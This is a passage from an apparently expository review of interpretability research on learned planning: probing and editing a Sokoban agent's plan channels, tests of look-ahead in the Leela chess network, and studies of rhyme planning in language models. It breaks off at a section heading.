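Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and probed it for two facts about every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers for each were up, down, left, right and never.

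The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score. For "left", this score combines the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct with the share of true "left" squares that it finds. They averaged the scores for the five answers, which gives the rare answers the same weight as "never".

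The smallest probes read only the 32 cell-state numbers at the square in question, and larger ones read a three-by-three block around it. The baseline probes are of the same kinds but read the raw board at the same squares. The table shows F1 scores, averaged across the possible answers, as percentages. For the network's probes, it shows the score from the best layer.

| Squares the probe reads | Agent's direction, network | Agent's direction, raw board | Box's direction, network | Box's direction, raw board |
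|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 85.6 | 22.6 | 93.5 | 25.4 |
| Three by three | 89.6 | 46.2 | 94.7 | 52.3 |

The one-square baseline was bound to do badly, because its only input was whether the square held a wall, a box or something else. The three-by-three baseline is a fairer comparison, and it still scored more than 40 points below the network. A linear probe can't compute a route from nine squares of raw board, so most of the information the probes read must come from the network's own computation.

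Reading the larger block doubled the baseline scores but added at most four points to the network's best scores. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network represents each direction mainly at the square it concerns. Probes scored fairly high on all three layers, so they couldn't show which layer the agent relies on.

The choice of labels mattered, as it had for Othello-GPT. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on a layer's entire state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network seems to organise its plan by place rather than by time, so a researcher who had tried only the future-action labels might have concluded that it hardly plans.

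Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes in 2024 on a network they had trained for eight times as long. Each probe used the 192 numbers in the hidden and cell states of all three layers at one square, recorded while the agent played hard levels. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The agent probe predicted the direction in which the agent would leave a square, whereas Bush and colleagues had used the direction of arrival. In Bush and colleagues' network, one-square probes were moderately worse at predicting departures than arrivals, so the labels may explain part of the lower score for agent directions in the 2024 paper.

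### Two ways to edit the plan

Both groups then edited the state to see whether the agent would follow a different plan. Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for the desired answer, p, to the state at the chosen square:

new state = state + p

Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the size of the change to the state:

new state = state + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − p · state)

Here p · state is the probe's score for the answer, ‖p‖² is the sum of the probe's squared weights, and α is the target score. The formula gives the smallest change that raises the score to α. For direction probes, the researchers also set the other answers' scores to zero.

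Suppose the weights are (3, 4) and the state is (1, 0), so the score is 3. Adding the weights to the state gives (4, 4) and a score of 28. With α = 13, the adaptive formula adds only 10/25 of the weights, which gives (2.2, 1.6) and a score of 13. If the score had been 20, the adaptive formula would have left the state unchanged, while simple addition would have raised the score to 45.

The two groups also used different tests. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the "never" direction along the short route and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

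Edits to the agent's path succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and edits to the box's route in 56% to 81%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time in most settings, though the rate varied widely between vectors. The 56% for box routes in the first layer is therefore modest evidence, but the 81% in the third layer is much stronger because random vectors succeeded only 4% of the time there.

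Another experiment connects the plan to thinking time. Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent failed all the levels without thinking steps and solved most when given enough of them. Editing the plan at the corridor's entrance also let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed, without any extra thinking time.

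### Prediction and control come apart

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their edits on about 24,000 cases from hard levels and measured how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. They also reported a best-case rate, for which they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without leaving a box obviously stuck.

| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Average effect of edits | Best case |
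|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box the agent will push | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target it will fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it could steer the agent. The next-box probe predicted slightly better than the agent-direction probe but had less effect, and both had far less effect than the box-direction probe.

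The best-case success rate is higher than the average partly because it needs only one of three attempts to work. If each attempt worked independently at the average rate, at least one would work in 1 − (1 − 0.071)³ = 19.8% of cases for the agent probe and 87.0% for the box probe. The measured values were 20.7% and 82.5%, so most of the increase from the average to the best case could come from the extra attempts.

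An edit may fail even when the agent uses the information that the probe reads. The researchers edited only the square that the box, target or agent currently occupied, and left the old plan in place everywhere else. They suggest that the contradiction between the edit and the old plan may have caused some failures. The agent also tended to ignore edits that would have left a box stuck against a wall.

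Agent edits worked better than box edits for Bush and colleagues but far worse for Taufeeque and colleagues. The two papers used different networks, levels and edits, so the figures alone can't show why the results differ.

### The plan in single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the network from the 2024 paper and inspected each of its 96 hidden-state channels while it played. They could read many of the channels without a probe. For example, a "box right" channel has strong values on the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right.

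| Group | Channels | What they represent |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Future steps in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future movement in several directions |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The next move |
| Next action, over the whole board | 4 | The next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, and some boxes and the agent |
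| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The researchers call the 59 channels in the top three groups path channels. They then traced how the plan becomes a move. Weights copy the box plan into the agent-movement channels, shifted by one square because the agent must stand behind a box to push it. The agent-movement channels add the agent's walk to the box. Four next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and four more spread that move over the whole board, where the final layers read it.

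The channels also contain details that the probes were poorly designed to find. Many channels are misaligned with the board by a square or two, so a single-square probe reads some of them at the wrong position. Others hold moves more than about ten steps away. If one box will be pushed right across a square and another will later be pushed down across it, a long-term "down" channel stores the later push until the agent has made the earlier one. The probes' labels covered only the next push from each square, so they left out the later push.

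Taufeeque and colleagues next edited channels directly on 10,000 moves. They counted a move as a success if they could make the agent take any alternative action, so their scores should be compared with the probes' best-case scores.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
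| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7% |

The difference between the channels and the probe is within the margins of error for boxes, but the channels were more than twice as effective for the agent's own movement, so the probe had understated their role there. The 53.2% measured for the agent-movement channels may still be too low, because it includes moves where the agent pushes a box. The researchers explain that these channels affect the choice only when the agent isn't pushing one.

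That explanation would also account for the opposite rankings in the two probe papers. In Bush and colleagues' agent levels, the agent chose its route while walking to the boxes, when its own movement plan should matter most. Nobody has tested this by running both kinds of edit on the same network and levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' weaker effects to weights on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Suppose channel a steers the agent, channel b only tends to be active at the same time, and both equal 1 when the agent is about to go left. A probe with a weight of 1 on channel a and 3 on channel b then gives a score of 4. If both channels start at 0, the smallest edit that produces this score adds 0.4 to channel a and 1.2 to channel b. The score now matches the one for a real plan to go left, but channel a has only 40% of its usual value. A larger edit would increase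 channel a more, but in the 2024 experiments, large edits could make the agent act at random.

An edit along a probe's direction can therefore understate what a place in the network does, whereas distributed alignment search can overstate it.

### Removing only what the network remembers

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels also store the plan from one move to the next. They set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the board and the channels they had not ablated. This ablation was unusually narrow because it erased what the channel had been storing but still let the channel take part in the current computation.

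| Channels whose memory they removed | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

Comparing only the first and last rows would be unfair, because removing more channels should do more damage. The random subset corrects for this by keeping the number removed at 37 in each case. Removing path channels then does about four times as much damage as removing the others, which is good evidence that the path channels hold most of the stored plan.

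The subset also gives some evidence about redundancy. If every path channel contributed equally and their losses added up, removing 37 of the 59 would lower the solve rate by 57.6 × 37/59 = 36.1%. The actual drop was 41.3%. If the channels were backups for one another, it should have been smaller than 36.1%, because the remaining 22 would have covered part of the loss.

This is only weak evidence against backups. The difference is about five points, and a level is either solved or not, so one forgotten push can make the agent fail the level, after which further losses don't change the score. But the result fits the researchers' explanation of why the network has several channels for each direction. Information moves only one square per convolution, so copies in different layers let the plan grow by several squares in each move. Other copies hold moves for different times. Channels with the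 same label therefore have different functions, and one can't always replace another.

Editing the next-action channels controls the agent 99.7% of the time, yet ablating the group they belong to caused a drop of only 10.5%. The network recomputes the next action from the path channels at every move, so erasing the previous one removes little information that the computation depends on. An edit, however, changes the value that the final layers are about to read. Its success shows that the decision passes through the next-action channels, much as denoising the last neuron in a chain restores a result that earlier parts computed. The small drop from ablation doesn't mean that the agent could play without these channels.

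A broader ablation had a very different result. When the researchers replaced the whole hidden state with its average at the start of each move, the agent solved no levels. Doing the same to the cell state lowered performance by only 21%. The two states look similar, so a probe could probably read a plan from either, but this network carries most of what it needs in the hidden state. Bush and colleagues had read and edited the cell state of their own network.

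### Whether the agent searches

All three papers conclude that the agent has a plan and acts on it, but they differ on whether it finds the plan by search. The 2025 paper describes the process in the most detail because it examines the weights that connect the path channels.

1. The input layers place short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
2. The connecting weights extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
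3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

Interventions support several of these steps. Multiplying the connecting weights by 1.2 helped the agent build longer paths, and it then solved zig-zag levels up to 25 squares wide instead of 15. To test the erasing of blocked paths, Taufeeque and colleagues took cases where a piece of path was about to lose more than half its strength next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This preserved the path in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. In one level, removing the weights between two competing directions left both routes active.

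Bush and colleagues had already described the process as a parallel search from both ends. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their evidence for evaluation was examples in which the decoded plan first ran through a blocked corridor and then switched to a longer route. When they added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to avoid it, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only some levels.

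The 2024 paper's stricter definition of search requires the agent to select the plan with the highest predicted value. With low confidence, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the agent doesn't do this. A probe on the whole board could predict the network's estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, but they suspected it was only counting the squares in the plan. Probes on single squares showed no sign of separate values for competing plans. The number of thinking steps a level needed also had little relation to the amount of work done by A*, a standard search algorithm.

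The 2025 paper partly answers this objection by showing two complete routes active at once before the agent selects one. Taufeeque and colleagues now argue that the strengths of the path channels act as a value function. They call the agent a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimizer.

One of their experiments weakens the argument. They started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares left to complete. If the agent compared the rewards, it would take the shorter route, because every step reduces the reward, but it took the longer one. When they left three squares to complete on the longer route and two on the shorter, it took the shorter. The agent seems to choose the route that connects first or most strongly. That is usually the shortest route, because paths normally grow at the same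 speed from the same starting points.

So the agent has competing plans and a way of selecting one, but whether it evaluates them depends on what counts as a value. The strength of a path channel gives useful information about a route's outcome, because it shows that the route is viable and nearly complete, but it doesn't measure how much reward the route would bring. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge this difference and consider it harmless here. Under the stricter 2024 definition, the evidence for search is still incomplete.

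The description of the mechanism is also incomplete. It doesn't explain what determines when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason. The researchers found similar channels and connecting weights in four more networks of the same design. They labeled those channels with an automatic method, which had an F1 score of 73.7% against their manual labels for the original network's box and agent channels.

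## A chess network: look-ahead found on selected puzzles

Unlike the Sokoban agent, which can build a plan gradually because it carries part of its state from one move to the next, the chess network that researchers have studied most has no memory between moves. It receives one position, runs through its layers once and outputs a move, so any look-ahead has to happen within that single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found good evidence of look-ahead on puzzles they had selected as likely to involve it.

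### One token per square

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and studied the network alone. A similar network without search has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, about the size of GPT-2 small. Each of the board's 64 squares is a token with its own state, and attention heads can carry information from any square to any other. The logit for a move depends only on the final states of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square).

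Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the first move is the one Leela has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's next move. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move. Since the final layer reads each move from the squares involved in that move, the researchers guessed that earlier layers would store information about the future rook move on h4.

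### Three kinds of evidence

They first tested this guess by patching. For each puzzle they made a corrupted position, with one small change that turns the right move into a bad one. They then copied the state of one square at one layer from the corrupted run into the clean run, and measured how far the log odds of the right move fell. For a probability p, the log odds are

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

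At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the other squares lowered them by 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because the researchers picked the most damaging of about 61 squares separately for each puzzle. They excluded two squares that matter for less interesting reasons: the one they had altered, which is the only difference in the input, and the first move's target, which feeds directly into the logit.

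The second kind of evidence comes from L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), which had by far the largest average effect of the network's 360 attention heads when patched. Its attention pattern has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. One of these weights controls how much the first move's target square reads from the third move's target square, and it was the largest weight in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting only this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

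A broader ablation affected more puzzles. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads that attend along the paths of knights, bishops or rooks. If the third move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of its target square, except back to the square the rook had come from. The network could still represent the move but had less access to its consequences. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

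The third kind of evidence is a probe that predicts the third move's target square. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U × state of y) · (V × state of the first move's target) + c

where training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. The probe is bilinear, which means that it multiplies information from two squares. It can therefore relate a square to the planned first move, whereas the linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B's maze could not relate a square to the goal. Its accuracy reached 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't doing all the work itself.

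The case that Leela uses the information the probe decodes rests on the patching and attention experiments, not on the probe itself. Jenner told Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024) that subtracting the probe's direction often harms Leela's play, but that random changes to Leela's internal state can do similar harm. The team had not shown that adding a probe direction makes Leela choose a particular different move, which is the kind of evidence that the edits to Othello-GPT's board had provided.

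### Choosing the puzzles and the corruptions

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line, and kept 22,500, or 2.5%. They used a much smaller chess network, with 390,000 weights, to judge which puzzles were hard.

| Requirement | Cut-off | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The small network misses the player's moves | At most 10% probability for each | Remove puzzles that simple rules can solve |
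| Leela finds the player's moves | At least 50% for each | Ensure that the winning line is the one to look for |
| The small network expects the opponent's reply | At least 50% | Leave only one likely continuation |

Two later papers that reuse these filters give the first and last cut-offs as 5% and 70%.

The researchers selected the corruptions in a similar way. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred changes, such as adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. It kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but lowered the small network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. It also discarded changes that made the position much better for the player. It then chose the remaining change that affected the small network's move probabilities least.

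This selection makes look-ahead easier to detect. As in the Louvre and Colosseum example, the two inputs determine what a patch can find. A small network treats the two positions almost the same, so the patch isolates something that Leela has computed and the small network has not. The filters also leave one known future move for each puzzle, so the researchers know which square to test.

But the selection also inflates the effects. Leela gives the right move a probability of at least 50% before the corruption, which is a log odds of 0 or more, and less than 10% after it, which is below −2.2. Every pair of positions therefore has a total effect of at least 2.2 that patching can trace to parts of the network. The average of 1.88 comes from positions in which a tiny change is decisive, so it does not measure how much Leela relies on look-ahead in an ordinary game.

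The corruptions may also favour the third move's square. A change that ruins the best move without affecting the small network will often do so by spoiling the follow-up, for example by guarding the square where the rook would land. A large effect on that square shows that Leela registers whether the follow-up works, but it is weaker evidence that this square matters more than others in positions where the best move depends on something else.

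A third difficulty is that a puzzle can be hard for a small network without requiring look-ahead. Leela has about 280 times as many weights and could have learned many more patterns, including some that span several moves. The filter removes puzzles that simple rules can solve, but it can't rule out that Leela solves the rest with more complicated rules instead of look-ahead.

Jenner and colleagues defend the selection by claiming only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and they note that human players also judge many positions without calculating. In the final version of the paper, they explain that they kept only solved puzzles because a failed puzzle has many possible wrong lines, and they wouldn't know which one to look for. They set the cut-offs after inspecting a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the results. These are good answers for a claim that look-ahead exists,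 but they don't allow any estimate of how common it is.

Even some of the selected puzzles show no effect. Jenner told Filan that the team could explain many of the exceptions it examined by hand, but that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers. Jenner guesses that the network always does some look-ahead, but that simpler rules are often enough to choose the move, so removing the look-ahead changes nothing. That would be another case of the max function, but the ablation would also have no effect if there were no look-ahead to remove.

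### Puzzles with a sacrifice

The filters also changed the mix of puzzles. The first and second moves land on the same square in 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the filtered ones. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it where it landed. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the small network does especially badly on sacrifices, so the filter keeps more of them.

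This matters because nearly all the effects were stronger in these puzzles. Suppose an intervention lowers the log odds by 2 when the squares match and by 0.5 when they differ. With the filtered mix, the average effect is 0.83 × 2 + 0.17 × 0.5 = 1.75. With the original mix, it is 0.47 × 2 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 1.21 for the same network.

In most of the tests, the effects followed the same pattern in both groups and differed only in size. For L12H12, however, when the first two moves landed on different squares, zeroing the single weight had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095, the reverse of the main result. The whole head also mattered much less in these puzzles. The claim that L12H12 carries information back from a future move therefore holds mainly for puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square, which the filters had made far more common.

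### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorts the puzzles more finely, by which moves land on the same square. Each label has one digit per move, in order, and moves to the same square share a digit. The label 112 therefore means that the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one.

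| Type | Where the moves land | Heads with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The reply captures on the first square | L12H12, with an average effect of 0.73 |
| 111 | All three on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The third move captures the piece that replied | None |
| 123 | Three different squares | None |

A researcher who started with type 123 puzzles would not have found L12H12 by patching one head at a time. Leela may still look ahead in these puzzles, with the work spread over several heads.

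Cruz also tested for look-ahead to later moves. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in puzzles of type 11223 but almost none in type 11233. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most types, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Probes also predicted the opponent's future moves with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves had no clear direct effect.

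L12H12 responded to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurred early or late in a line. For instance, when the opponent's fourth move captured on the third move's square, the head carried information back from the fifth. Cruz takes this as a sign of a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance. The mechanism could be a reusable step in a calculation or a tactical pattern that Leela recognises anywhere in a line. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

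The original study followed one line per puzzle, so it couldn't show whether Leela compares lines. To test this, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for ones where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and found 609 that met all the conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other line. We would expect this if Leela weighs the two continuations, but the effects were modest and some groups had only a few dozen puzzles.

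Jenner told Filan about a related trial on a few puzzles with two ways to start a checkmate. Intervening on either one alone left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, but intervening on both lowered the estimate by more than the separate effects combined. The team never turned this into a full experiment. If the result holds generally, an experimenter who disrupts one line of play at a time will miss look-ahead whenever a second line also wins.

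### Solutions that disappear before the output

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, which excluded any case in which Leela looks ahead correctly but still plays the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of likely examples of such cases.

They used a version of the logit lens, a method for reading a network's provisional answer partway through its computation. To get Leela's answer at a given layer, they replaced everything later layers would add with zero and passed the result to the output stage. The answers improve with depth. In a tournament between the layers, the rating was 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the whole network.

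Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the right first move ranks highest at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using filters otherwise like those of the original study. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela replaces the right move with a quiet one.

The look-ahead tests gave much the same results as before. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe's accuracy on the third move reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches on random squares.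 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test met this criterion.

So an algorithm found inside a network may not decide what the network does. Someone who found the winning third move in Leela's state, and saw that L12H12 carried information about it, would reasonably expect Leela to play the winning first move, but in the forgotten puzzles it never does.

It is less certain that look-ahead produced the earlier solutions. The provisional answers come from weak players, which could sometimes rank the right move first for a simpler reason than look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore tested 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at the second-last layer. Zeroing the L12H12 weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed the head's other weights instead.

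Zeroing the corresponding weight in head L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. Sandmann and colleagues say that L13H3 partly backs up L12H12, so ablating one head understates the role of look-ahead. The two figures don't show whether L13H3 starts compensating when L12H12 is ablated, as in self-repair, or carries the same information all along. Sandmann and colleagues treat both figures as lower bounds, since information could also travel by other routes. For more than half of these puzzles, though, nobody has shown that the earlier solution depended on look-ahead.

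### Steering against safe play

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention layer, so the final MLP displaces it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe moves. They scored each move with formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine with hand-written rules for king safety and threats. The answers from later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect Leela's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

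To test whether this preference causes the failures, they calculated the direction at layer 13 that most increases Leela's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the network's state at that layer the opposite way. Leela then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit led Leela to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had solved before. Pushing the state in random directions helped far less.

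Some of this gain probably comes from making Leela play more boldly, because the right move in these puzzles is usually a check, a capture or a sacrifice. In the general set, the edit recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Puzzles that an earlier layer had solved were therefore much more likely to be solved after the edit, though Leela may also have been closer to solving them to begin with. The edit was also large, at half the typical size of the state. The result is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but Sandmann and colleagues don't identify the mechanism behind that preference.

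The researchers ruled out one other explanation, that the network had been trained to prefer the wrong move. Leela's network learns to match the results of the engine's search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move. They suggest that Leela learned a preference that works in ordinary games but fails in some rare positions.

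*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in a newer Leela network by another method. Lin and colleagues approximated each attention and MLP layer with a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time, and traced which features affect each candidate move. In one position, White could give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced this preference to features that gave too much weight to defence. They also measured the pathways behind candidate moves more generally, and found that these ran largely in parallel, were spread over many features, and converged on each move's own squares only towards the end of the network.

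## Rhyme planning in language models: three methods, three different maps

Researchers know in advance what a plan for a rhyming couplet would have to contain, as they do with Jenner and colleagues' chess puzzles. The first line fixes the sound that must end the second, and a model has to write several words before it reaches that rhyme. It might improvise, finding a rhyme only at the last word, or it might plan, choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it.

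### A planned word at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how it reached "rabbit", they used a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the model's MLP layers with 30 million simpler features, much as Lin and colleagues did with the layers of a chess network. They then calculated which features had activated which others.

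Important features in the trace were active on the line-break token, before the model had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected to find improvisation. Features on the word "it" activated features for the rhyme sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The same "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the second line, as if the model had started a comparison so that the line could end with "rabbit".

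Interventions on the model supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model reworded the line so that it could end in "habit". They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", one token position at a time, and this changed the final word only when done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. The scoring may have been slightly generous, since one of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

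This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The test of positions used features for whole words, so it locates only the planned word. The rhyme sound could also be available at "it".

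### Steering vectors in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using a much cheaper method. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ing" and "-ight". To replace one rhyme with another, they added a steering vector to the state of a single token:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the old rhyme)

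The factor of 1.5 means that the state moves by 1.5 times the average difference between the two rhymes. Maar and colleagues tried this shift at the rhyme word and at the line break, in every layer. For each model and pair of rhymes, they kept the layer and position with the largest effect.

Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally completed the original one. The middle of the line could change too. Gemma2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

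Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in the second line lead up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model supply the missing word. Every model chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, and the models did about as well on lines written under steering as on normal ones. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present even in models with a billion weights.

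Steering alone can't support that conclusion, because the rhyme word was the only position where it worked in every model, typically in early layers. The model's internal state there is still close to a record of the word, so changing it is much like changing the word in the prompt, which would make even a model that improvises end the line differently. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

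The case for universal planning therefore rests mainly on the test with the deleted first line. That test is good evidence that the words lead towards the rhyme, although the topic may explain part of the result, since a line about the evening might end in "night" without any planning. The steered lines make this explanation less likely because their first lines belong to a different rhyme, but a steering vector may also encode the typical topics of the lines used to make it.

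The fixed strength of 1.5 may disturb some models much more than others. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the steering on three of the models and found that the average difference, which is multiplied by 1.5, had a length of 4.0 in a small Llama model and 116.1 in a small Gemma model. These lengths don't prove that the disturbance is uneven, because Gemma's ordinary states may also be larger. A fair comparison would divide each length by the typical size of a state in that model.

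Maar and colleagues had less success steering toward a specific word. When they tried to make a line end in "night" or "light", the word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. In these models, the rhyme sound seems to be fixed more firmly than the word, whereas the features in Haiku represented particular words.

### Decodable at the line break, but seldom used

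In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) applied probes and patching to 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word the model would end the second line with.

In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

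A probe could succeed at the line break without finding a plan. The line break comes just after the rhyme word, so the model's state there may contain a copy of that word's sound. A probe could use this to learn that lines ending in "fright" often lead to "night". Ma and Rui accept that this information could collect at the line break without any later computation using it.

They used patching to test whether the model uses the rhyme information. They took pairs of prompts whose first lines differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the whole state of one token from one run into the other. The table shows how often the second line switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

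| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded to patching at the line break. In that model, patching the rhyme word worked in early layers and lost its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The success rate for patching the line break peaked at 0.63 in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.78. Ma and Rui call this a handoff from the rhyme word to the line break.

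Gemma-3-12B shows the difference between decoding and use most clearly. A probe predicted the future rhyme better from the line break than from the next word, but replacing the line break's state never changed the rhyme. The line break could still have been a second source, with its effect hidden because the rhyme word kept supplying the original sound. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B provide evidence against this explanation in their own case. Patching the rhyme word in those models stayed effective across the layers, even after the line break had received its own copy of the original sound. If later words relied on that copy, it should have preserved the original rhyme. The copy could still be a backup that matters only when the model has no access to the rhyme word.

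All the patching results rest on five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each. Ma and Rui rightly treat the pair as the unit of evidence, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Resampling only five values tends to give too narrow an interval. A standard t-interval based on the same spread would run from about 0.39 to 0.87, still far above the other models' rates. The difference between models is therefore much better established than the size of the effect.

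The prompts also supplied the start of the second line, such as "and hoped that" after the line about fright. The experiment could therefore test whether the line break controls the rhyme, but not whether it affects the second line's opening words.

### Five heads together, almost nothing from three

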